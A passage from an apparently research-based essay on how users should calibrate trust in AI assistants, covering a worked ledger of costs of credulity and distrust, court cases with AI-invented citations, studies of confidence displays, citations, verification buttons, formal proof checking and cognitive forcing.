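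This helps only if she sees the new answers. Someone who trusts an assistant too much keeps using it and may eventually run into its errors, but someone who has stopped using it gets no new evidence, so her estimate stays at 0.50 however good the assistant becomes. Blanket distrust can therefore last much longer than the faults that caused it. Occasionally testing the assistant on questions whose answers she already knows would be an easy way to get that evidence.

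A better record won't be enough to make some users trust AI. *The Scaling Paradox* adds that patients may go on discounting AI in medical diagnosis because their distrust comes from a belief that only a human can understand what is unique about their case, rather than from the AI's errors.

Users can also trust an updated system too much. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that people may assume the newest version is the best. It also describes how the joint performance of people and a system can drop after an update and recover only as users learn what has changed. A user who doesn't know about an update can't tell which of her past experiences with the system still apply.

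Distrust learned from an older model can still be justified. Someone who caught GPT-3.5 inventing references has good reason to think that current models answer many questions better, but the audit by Topaz and colleagues showed that she is still right to suspect bare references. She should retest her distrust task by task, starting with the tasks where a good answer would help her most and a bad one would be easy to spot.

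## What credulity, distrust and swinging between them cost

A credulous user keeps acting on false answers, while a user who distrusts an assistant and never tests it again keeps rejecting good ones. Someone who trusts an assistant too much until it fails, and too little afterwards, makes the first mistake and then the second. Using the same set of numbers for all three cases makes these losses easier to compare.

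### A ledger of 100 claims

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 90 of them true, and the user can tell two kinds apart. Seventy are general statements on well-documented subjects, and one of these is false. The other 30 are exact details, such as references and doses, and nine of these are false. The user gains 10 points for accepting a true claim, loses 50 for accepting a false one, and loses 3 for each conclusive check. She neither gains nor loses points for rejecting a claim. The last column shows the results if she loses only 5 points for accepting a false claim.

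| What the user does | Total if a falsehood costs 50 | Total if a falsehood costs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 400 | 850 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between the two | 200 | 425 |
| Checks everything | 600 | 600 |
| Accepts general statements, checks details | 760 | 805 |

If each falsehood a user accepts loses her 50, accepting everything leaves her with 400, because she gains 900 from the true claims and loses 500 on the false ones. If she checks only the details, she ends up with 760. The general statements give her 640, after a loss of 50 on a falsehood, and the details give her 120, after she subtracts 90 for checking. Checking everything would leave her with 600, which is 160 less, because checking the general statements takes 210 and avoids only a single loss of 50.

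When a falsehood costs only 5, even the details aren't worth checking, because a check costs 3 and saves 1.5 on average. Under the checking rule, she therefore accepts everything. A calibrated user would then behave exactly like a credulous one until the stakes rose.

Blanket distrust does worse than credulity in both columns because this assistant is right nine times in ten. Credulity does worse once each accepted falsehood loses more than 90. If each one loses 200, accepting everything loses 1,100 overall, while accepting general statements and checking details still gains 610.

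A user who alternates between credulity and distrust gets the average of the two extremes' results, provided that her switches are unrelated to which claims are false. She might appear moderate in a survey because she accepts half of what she reads. When each falsehood she accepts loses her 50, accepting a claim unchecked gains her 4 on average. If an error makes her reject the next 20 claims, she forgoes 80, which is more than the 50 she lost to the error. Rejecting 20 details instead would have avoided a loss of 160, because she loses 8 on average for each detail she accepts unchecked.

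The ledger understates the harm of distrust by counting a rejected claim as zero, since the woman on warfarin could bleed if she rejects a true warning. It also assumes that someone who rejects an answer goes without one, which can overstate the harm. If she can get the answer from a pharmacist at a loss of 3, distrusting the assistant is no different from checking everything, and she gains 600. Blanket distrust therefore does the most harm to people with nobody else to ask, including those who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor.

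The ledger also assumes that she can sort the claims. If she can't, and each falsehood counts as a loss of 50, her best option is to check everything, which leaves her 160 worse off than sorting would. The ledger treats every falsehood as equally harmful, although the harm from one serious bleed could outweigh the benefit of years of good recipes. It also counts only her own losses, although other people may bear most of the harm.

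### How a swing might arise

The swing plausibly happens in three steps. After a run of satisfactory answers, a user relies on the assistant more than the evidence justifies. The user then sees an obvious error and trusts it less on every subject, but gradually returns to it because it is convenient.

The first step produces what Kasneci and Kasneci call "calibration debt". They argue that the gap between actual and justified reliance grows when fluency, speed and convenience replace checking. Severe failures may be too rare to close the gap, so people may first discover it in a case that matters. Their graph illustrates this process but plots no data.

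Suppose an assistant gives 50 answers and gets five wrong, but the user notices only one of the errors because the others cause no visible trouble. She puts its accuracy at 98% when it is 90%. With a loss of 50 per falsehood, she should check any claim that is less than 94% likely to be true, so she stops checking when she ought to continue. If the error she noticed came last, it lowered her estimate only from 100% to 98%. Her trust would collapse only if she took that error as a sign of a problem much wider than one wrong answer in 50.

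Reliance rises with good experience, at least when people learn which answers were right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who disagreed with the adviser that was always right went with its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the adviser that was right half the time, the rate fell from 77% to 54%, and for the one that was always wrong, it fell from 56% to 35%. Both of these rates rose again in the fifth conversation, but the students had been very unsure about that question, so the apparent swing back doesn't necessarily mean they had forgotten the earlier errors.

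A few studies have followed people for longer. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they recognised its imperfections. It also reports that trust in repeated legal tasks depended partly on when errors occurred. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) tracked people for three weeks as they asked chatbots subjective questions about their lives. This use rose significantly among people with a flattering chatbot but not among those with a balanced or challenging one, though a direct comparison found no difference between the three trends. None of these findings shows that reliance rose faster than the evidence warranted. The logistics professionals may have been right to trust their system, and personal questions seldom have an answer to check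 against.

Experiments have also shown the second step. In Dhuliawala's study, more than half of the drop in participants' bets carried over from maths to trivia or the reverse. Outside the laboratory, the reaction is often milder. About half of the ChatGPT users Ryser and colleagues surveyed said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust. One said they had become a bit suspicious but didn't use ChatGPT any less, so trust can fall without reliance falling. Another had gone back to ordinary web searches.

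The third step is conjecture. Dhuliawala's participants hardly recovered their confidence, but they had to judge every answer, so trusting the AI saved them no effort. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recorded 182 conversations between eight people and AI models over two weeks. Participants revised their ratings of some answers after trying them or checking them elsewhere, and their trust ratings shifted most clearly. Two weeks is too short to show whether people who lose trust gradually regain it.

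*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study based on interviews with 36 users, contains the longest account, which covers two years. A PhD student who used R for statistics began by handing the work to ChatGPT, then found that they had forgotten how to do it themselves. The student now tries other sources first and keeps ChatGPT for ideas and for tasks that don't need complete accuracy. The student's lab has also restricted its use. This shift from reliance to caution is half a swing at most, and the student described it from memory. Lost skill seems to have prompted it as much as any false answer did. To observe a whole swing, researchers would have to follow the same people for months as errors occur naturally, and record what they check as well as how much trust they report.

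### Invented court cases

The first well-known case of lawyers relying on a chatbot's invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over a serving cart that hit Roberto Mata's knee on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, usually worked in state courts and used ChatGPT to research an unfamiliar question of federal law. ChatGPT made up several decisions, which Schwartz cited in a filing. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after reading it for style. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

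Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, but he explained the result away and still put the decision before the court. He testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own" and supposed that the decision was unpublished or hard to get. The text of the decision should have worried him too. It starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes a plaintiff called Anish Varghese who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

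Much of the harm fell on people who had never used ChatGPT. Castel lists the time and money the other side spends exposing fake cases, the court's time, and the genuine arguments a client may be unable to make. A lawyer who counts only his own losses will therefore check too little, and a fine gives him more reason to check by adding to those losses.

Lawyers kept making the mistake seen in *Mata* despite the publicity around the case, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had expected to deter them. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 116 cases in May 2025, 712 by late December according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026 according to Vaquill, a company that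 sells legal data. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many fake citations go unnoticed. The increase may partly reflect closer checking by judges. Some entries record no punishment. Of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money, and the median sum was $3,000.

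Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) describes 19 US matters in more detail. Four of them show how much the errors and penalties vary.

| Case | What went wrong | What the court did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, 2025 | A lawyer had ChatGPT improve his drafts and other AI tools check them. In the opening brief, 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fake. | Fined him $10,000 |
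| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases. Corrected versions left out the fakes but kept the statements of law. | Ordered two lawyers to pay $110,204 and dismissed the claims |
| *United States v. Farris*, Sixth Circuit, 2026 | A lawyer used an AI tool made for legal research. Every case was real, but three quotations were not. | Removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal |
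| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Briefs cited nonexistent cases, and the lawyers blamed typing errors. | Fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months |

The Oregon sum was the largest US amount in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Only $15,500 of it was a penalty, and the rest was the other side's legal fees. The client lost more than her lawyers did. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that she had sued her brothers for $12 million over the family winery and the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot bring it again. He also held her partly responsible for the AI errors.

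Courts do not impose penalties like these for credulity alone. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the judges wrote that they might have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The judges also warned that real cases that AI describes wrongly may be more dangerous in the long run than invented ones, because finding those mistakes can take a close reading of the source. A lawyer who only checks that each case exists will miss them.

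One case in the tracker, *Coomer v. Lindell*, comes close to the relapse predicted by the account of swings. In July 2025, a judge fined a lawyer and his firm for a filing with nearly 30 defective citations, after he admitted using AI. In May 2026, the court fined them again for misdescribing a case. The court doubted that the new error was purely human, but it didn't establish that he was relying on AI again.

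### Correct advice that people ignored

Losses from distrust are harder to find than losses from credulity. A judge can discover that a case cited by an AI doesn't exist, but court records won't show that a lawyer discarded a correct citation. Credulity therefore looks more common, whether or not it is.

Experimenters can count these losses because they know which advice was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports a 45% rejection rate for correct advice. A user who rejected true claims at that rate would turn down about 40 of the 90 in the ledger and lose 405. The credulous user loses 500 if each of the ten falsehoods subtracts 50, but only 50 if each subtracts 5.

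Other experiments found smaller losses. In Jones's third experiment, students without feedback kept their wrong answer in 19% of the early disagreements where the adviser was right. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed under 4% of their chances to adopt correct advice.

People also miss correct answers when they don't consult the AI. In Shaw and Nave's study, when the AI had the right answer, participants made most of their mistakes on puzzles for which they hadn't consulted it. Ignoring the assistant was often wise because it was wrong half the time, but people who ignored one that is nearly always right would miss many correct answers.

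Ignoring good advice isn't always a sign of distrust, since people may be too sure of themselves. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that people with low trust in an assistant are more likely to disregard its next correct recommendation, and that people with high trust are more likely to accept a wrong one. Dhuliawala's experiment supports the idea that lost trust is costly. Participants earned less after the confident errors, and because the questions were fictional, they had no knowledge of their own to be too sure of.

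### Warnings that lower belief in true claims

Warning people about false claims can make them more distrustful. For instance, the general tips that Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu tested lowered belief in real headlines almost as much as in false ones.

Researchers disagree about whether training does better. Seabrooke and colleagues found no benefit when they repeated the Indian study of the *Bad News* game, which suggests that the original study's second set of headlines was easier to judge. But with only 150 participants, they could have missed a small effect like those a few later experiments reported.

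A warning that leaves people no better at telling true claims from false ones can still be worth giving if accepting false claims does enough harm. The user discussed earlier accepted 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones before a warning, and 75% and 27% after it. The table shows her total over 100 claims, 90 of them true.

| Cost of accepting a falsehood | Before the warning | After the warning |
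| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 785 | 662 |
| 50 | 560 | 540 |
| 200 | −190 | 135 |

The warning leaves her 123 worse off when errors are trivial, makes little difference at 50, and leaves her 325 better off when errors are dangerous. A general warning therefore suits questions about drugs better than questions about recipes, but a notice under every answer applies to both.

These totals apply if she rejects the claims she has begun to doubt. The warning makes her doubt about 16 more claims, of which roughly 13 or 14 are true. If she checks those claims instead, counting 3 for each check and 50 for each falsehood, her total rises to about 628, compared with 560 if she had never seen the warning.

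## Showing users how sure the AI is and what its claims rest on

A general warning makes users doubt every claim a little more. An assistant could instead indicate which claims to doubt, by hedging some answers and stating others flatly, or it could show where its claims come from so that users can check them. Either kind of signal might improve users' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true claims from false ones, or it might just shift their criterion, so that they accept more or fewer claims whether or not they are true.

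### When a hedge is worth heeding

An assistant can express doubt with a number ("70% sure"), a phrase ("I think", "probably"), coloured highlighting of doubtful words, or a refusal to answer. According to *U-Lens* (2026), earlier studies found that verbal hedges can change how much people trust an answer, how accurate they think it is and whether they rely on it. But these changes are useful only if the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

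The assistant in the earlier ledger makes 100 claims, 90 of them true. The user gains 10 for accepting a true claim, loses 50 for accepting a false one and loses 3 for each conclusive check. If the assistant hedges 20 claims, those might include eight of the ten false ones when the hedges are informative, but only about two when they are random.

| | Informative hedges | Random hedges |
| --- | --- | --- |
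| True claims among the 80 unhedged | 78 | 72 |
| True claims among the 20 hedged | 12 | 18 |
| Total if she checks only the hedged claims | 740 | 440 |
| Total if she checks everything | 600 | 600 |

With informative hedges, an unhedged claim is 97.5% likely to be true. Checking isn't worthwhile above 94%, so she can accept the claim. With random hedges, hedged and unhedged claims are both 90% likely to be true, so she should check them all. If she relies on the random hedges anyway, she ends up 160 worse off than if she had checked everything.

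She might also reject hedged claims instead of checking them. If the hedges were informative, she would reject 80% of the false claims and only 13% of the true ones, which would increase her sensitivity. If the hedges were random, she would reject 20% of each, which would only make her stricter.

If an AI refuses to answer when it is too unsure, the developer sets the threshold for every user. A user who can't check an answer should reject a claim about drugs if it is less than 83% likely to be true, but when little is at stake she should accept anything above 33%. No single threshold suits both cases, so it helps if the AI states its confidence and lets her apply her own. Refusals are hard to overlook, but they don't guarantee that the remaining answers are correct, as Claude Opus 4.8's invented references showed in the audit by Topaz and colleagues.

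### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Researchers often measure an AI's confidence calibration by its expected calibration error. They sort its answers into groups by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. An assistant that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. If it claimed 60% confidence in every answer, its error would be zero, but the score still wouldn't help users pick out the wrong answers. A useful score has to be accurate on average and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

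The participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to correct for a score that was always too high, but they got fifty rounds of immediate feedback. An ordinary user who reads "95% sure" about a drug interaction has little choice but to believe the number. If claims with that label are true only 70% of the time, the number leads her to skip a check she badly needs.

Language models tend to overstate their confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites Ulmer and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models hedge little because they are biased toward sounding helpful and decisive.

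When models do hedge, their wording may not reflect their internal state. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model expresses in words from its internal confidence, which researchers can estimate from the probabilities it computes. Citing Yona and colleagues (2024), the paper reports that the two often don't match. A hedge can therefore mislead because the internal probability is inaccurate or because the wording misrepresents it. Even if neither problem occurs, one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%.

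Models also seem to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in exam answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. Calibration was worse for the models' own answers, because confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy. The difference was largest when models expressed confidence in words, where it averaged 26.8%. This is evidence against flattery as the explanation, since a flattering model should be more confident in the user's answers. A user might get a better-calibrated estimate by pasting the assistant's answer into a new conversation as if it were her own, though the study didn't test people doing this.

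Developers can correct much of this in training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to state better confidence scores. On one set of 500 questions, the share of its wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 84.8% to 13.3%, while accuracy rose from 22.4% to 28.0%. On another set, the share fell from 92.2% to 4.0%, accuracy stayed at about 36%, and calibration error fell from 0.459 to 0.085.

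A model could achieve most of that fall by becoming less confident about everything, and if it is usually wrong, this would also improve its calibration. The researchers report that right and wrong answers also became easier to tell apart in the model's internal states, so it probably did more than lower its confidence. Llama-3-8B is far behind current assistants, and a method that works on quiz questions may not work on medical advice. Still, it seems that training can reduce overconfidence.

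### What people do with uncertainty displays

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing an AI's confidence helps users. The 192 US participants all had degrees but no medical job. Each answered eight hard two-option medical questions with the help of answers GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, a second saw one confidence score per answer, a third saw a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the less certain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

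The table shows the share of the AI's answers that people adopted. The values in the last two columns come from applying the earlier formulas to those shares. A lower criterion means people accepted answers more readily.

| Display | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| One score per answer | 77% | 55% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
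| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

Shading the doubtful words raised people's agreement with the AI to 73%, from 67% without any display. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so the shading mainly shifted people's criterion toward agreeing, while designers usually intend the opposite. No display significantly changed how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, so the low d′ for the single score could be due to chance. The share of correct final answers was also about the same in every group, at 62–66%.

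The shading may have been a poor guide to errors, because it showed the probability that the model had assigned to each word. A word can be improbable merely because several synonyms would fit, and a false dose can be quite probable. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models' scores often stay high for wrong answers, and they deliberately didn't select answers with good scores. Some participants treated the shaded words as a guide to what needed checking. Others may have taken all the unshaded words as confirmed, although the experiment can't show this.

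The step-by-step diagram led people to search less but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. Those who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for the group with no display, and clicked on fewer links. They were also less confident in their own answers. Their accuracy didn't fall measurably, so they may have skipped searches that wouldn't have helped, but the scores they were using hadn't improved their judgement either.

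In a much larger experiment, highlighting instead lowered people's trust in the AI's answers and their willingness to share them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some answers had low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and others also had high-confidence passages in green. The drops were smaller when green was included.

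People rated whole answers, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they doubted just the orange passages or everything on the page. But they also clicked less and spent less time on highlighted answers, whereas we would expect someone trying to resolve a doubt about a specific passage to click more and spend longer. These results fit a general loss of trust better than sharper judgement. The two experiments' results can differ because one measured how credible people found an answer and the other measured whether they adopted it. With shading, the medical participants agreed with the AI more, but their confidence in it didn't change significantly.

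Hedged wording can also make people rely on a system more. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Some drivers saw a range instead of a single figure. Some of these drivers also saw "you will earn" replaced with a statement about what a driver following the schedule earns on average. Ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making possible errors visible. The hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much. That could be sensible, because it is easier to plan around an estimate that allows for variation than around one that sounds exact and turns out wrong.

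Small differences in phrasing also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

A hedge might help more by sending people to the source than by lowering their trust. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025). Participants read a chatbot's answers to obscure quiz questions and could click a button to see the source. Half the answers were wrong. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After looking, they adopted 58% of the answers that the source supported and 16% of the answers whose source was about something else.

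The study had only six participants, and some of its numbers are odd. Its totals imply that when people didn't open the source, they adopted almost every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one. They couldn't have told the two kinds of source apart without opening them. The "I'm not sure" phrase also appeared regardless of whether the answer was right, so it couldn't have helped anyone choose which sources to open. The jump from 30% to 70% is little more than a reason to run a proper experiment.

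### Citations that few people open

A citation is a different sort of signal because users can check it to learn whether a particular claim has support. But if they notice the citation without checking it, it can raise their trust in true and false claims alike.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages the system had found for earlier participants' questions, so any relevance was accidental.

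People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some of them noticed that the random citations were irrelevant. The system generated each answer first and then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations weren't the answer's sources.

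People checked the citations in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check, so people presumably read the sources even less often. People who checked reported less trust in the answer, but this doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, since doubt may have made them check. Answers with random citations that people had checked got an average rating of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may therefore cancel the trust that a citation adds, but there were too few checks to be sure.

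Li and Aral's participants distinguished even less between good and bad sources. Broken or invented links raised their trust in an AI answer as much as valid ones did. Links, unlike highlighting, led people to click more and spend longer on the answer. Explaining how AI search works did not change trust on average. In both experiments, citations mostly lowered the criterion, and any gain in sensitivity depends on the minority of people who look at the sources.

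AI assistants often appeal to research or experts without linking to a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to an assistant's answer, taken from two collections of conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In about three-quarters of these exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In that group, 31.9% of the assistants' answers appealed to some authority, such as research, reports or experts, while 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were barely more likely than others to include a link (correlation 0.03).

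The gap is probably smaller than it looks from those figures. A hand check suggested that only about two-thirds of the appeals to authority the software detected were real, which would reduce 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% counts only web addresses that survived in the saved text, and users may have seen more on screen. For example, Perplexity, a search assistant that normally displays its sources, had addresses in only 0.5% of its saved answers. Even so, users can't check an unnamed "study". If the assistant tells the woman on warfarin that "research shows" ibuprofen is safe for her, it gives her a reason to feel that evidence exists without giving her any.

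Users visibly questioned 28.7% of the checkable answers, either by asking for evidence or confirmation, which Biswas and Lin call "checking", or by disputing the answer, which Biswas and Lin call "challenging". This is much higher than 9.8%, but the two rates measure different things. Someone who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although she is only asking the same model again. The logs don't record clicks or private checking, so a user who phoned a pharmacist and then carried on with the conversation counts as accepting. A model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

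How often users questioned answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers they could have checked. This may be partly because some users were cautious and partly because some assistants kept getting things wrong.

In Biswas and Lin's study, hedges made little difference to what users did next. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the odds of checking rather than accepting were about 10% higher, and the odds of challenging about 4% higher. The pattern was clearer in technical help, where users checked hedged answers more and challenged them less. That is roughly what one would hope for, since a user who sees doubt about a printer fix can ask a diagnostic question. Users challenged refusals more often, and when they were looking for information, the odds of challenging were almost three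 times as high after a refusal. These comparisons can't show whether users questioned the right answers, because the study didn't assess which answers were true.

### A button marked "verify"

Interfaces can also include tools that do some of the checking. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), the experiment on conversational chatbots and false health information, also compared four designs: no verification tool, an icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional verification button, and a verification button that people had to click before continuing. The required button is a mild form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

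Liao and Sundar attribute the greater trust in the conversational version to a mental shortcut. People tend to think of machines as mechanical, unable to make subjective judgements or detect emotions, and this makes them sceptical. A conversational reply makes this thought less likely to come to mind, so people become less sceptical. That scepticism may not have been warranted, since being mechanical is no handicap in answering whether ginger works better than chemotherapy.

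Using the verification option made the false information less credible to participants, but the icon alone did not. According to McVerry, nearly half of the participants used the tool when they had the choice, far more than the share of answers people checked in Ding's experiment. A prominent button in a study about one answer is easier to remember than a small number after the tenth answer.

Because everything the chatbot said was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people doubt every answer equally would have produced the same result as one that exposed errors. To tell these apart, researchers would have to include true answers and check whether people still trusted them after clicking the button.

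### Claims that carry their own proof

For a few claims, a user can check the evidence so thoroughly that the reliability of the source hardly matters. For example, she can confirm that a completed sudoku has each digit once in every row, column and box, whether a champion or a random number generator filled it in.

A much harder case arose in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science (New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows exponentially whatever the method, and is always at least 2 to the power δn for some fixed δ above zero.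 According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results it has already checked. It catches nearly every false proof, so t in the earlier formula for imperfect checks is almost 1, and no human has to follow the argument. If an AI produced a hundred bad proofs for every good one, mathematicians could discard the bad ones unread. A failed check is weaker evidence against the claim itself, though, since a true claim may have a bad proof.

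Users still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and the claim in English. Checking that match takes human judgement. Suppose the definition of running time counted any operation on a number of any length as one step. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that such a machine could solve 3-SAT quickly by packing a huge amount of work into single multiplications. Lean would rightly accept a proof of that, but the proof would not refute the hypothesis, which is about realistic computers.

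Someone has to read the definitions and confirm that they contain no such loophole. This takes expertise, but the definitions are far shorter than the proof, and many experts can check them independently. Fortnow also reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which is further evidence. Most people will still learn of the result by testimony. A newspaper reader who believes it no longer has to trust the AI, but she is still trusting the reporter and the experts who read the formal statement.

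A formal proof can't by itself establish that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, because its premises would be facts about bleeding in actual patients. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from a set of trial results, but not that the trials were run properly. "Safe" would also need an exact definition covering the dose, the length of treatment and how much extra risk is acceptable. The woman's age and medical history would be further premises that Lean can't verify. Claims about yesterday's news, a restaurant's opening hours or what a friend meant by a message are no easier to formalise.

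Parts of an everyday answer can be checked almost as well. A computer can redo the arithmetic, run the code or confirm that a quoted sentence appears on the linked page. Marchal and colleagues call for technical provenance systems to support trust in AI, and a reliable record of where a claim came from would make quotations easier to check. A quoted sentence can be genuine and still not support what the assistant says about it, which is the same weakness as with the formal statement in Lean. But if the assistant quotes the leaflet's warning about painkillers and names the heading it appears under, the woman can find the warning in the leaflet in the box and read the lines around it, so she depends on the leaflet instead of the assistant.

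## Getting users to check, and keeping trust proportionate after an error

A quotation from the leaflet protects the woman on warfarin only if she checks it against the leaflet, and few people look at the sources an assistant gives them. Designers can add a step that makes her think before she accepts the answer. They can also help her find out afterwards whether the answer was right, which gives her better grounds for trusting or doubting the next one.

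### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a quick judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried it on people using AI. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

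Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to choose their own swap first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
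| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the rounded averages, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so underreliance probably rose as overreliance fell. At the same rates, if the AI had been right nine times in ten, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

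Participants also rated the forced designs more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. They didn't like or trust the forced designs significantly less. The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show which one a designer should choose.

Kubsch cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who worked with LSAT questions, among the evidence that explanations can make people accept more of an AI's answers, whether or not they are right. Many designers had hoped that explanations would be enough, because users who saw the AI's reasons could spot the bad ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may instead make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. They describe a study in which explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers.

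Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation that is as hard to assess as the original problem doesn't lower that effort, so people ignore it. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), their five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Checking a suggested route through a maze, for instance, is easier than finding one, but an explanation of how two drugs interact may be no easier to judge than whether to combine them.

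### Forcing with language models

Language models produce long plans and drafts, which take more effort to review than a suggested ingredient. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

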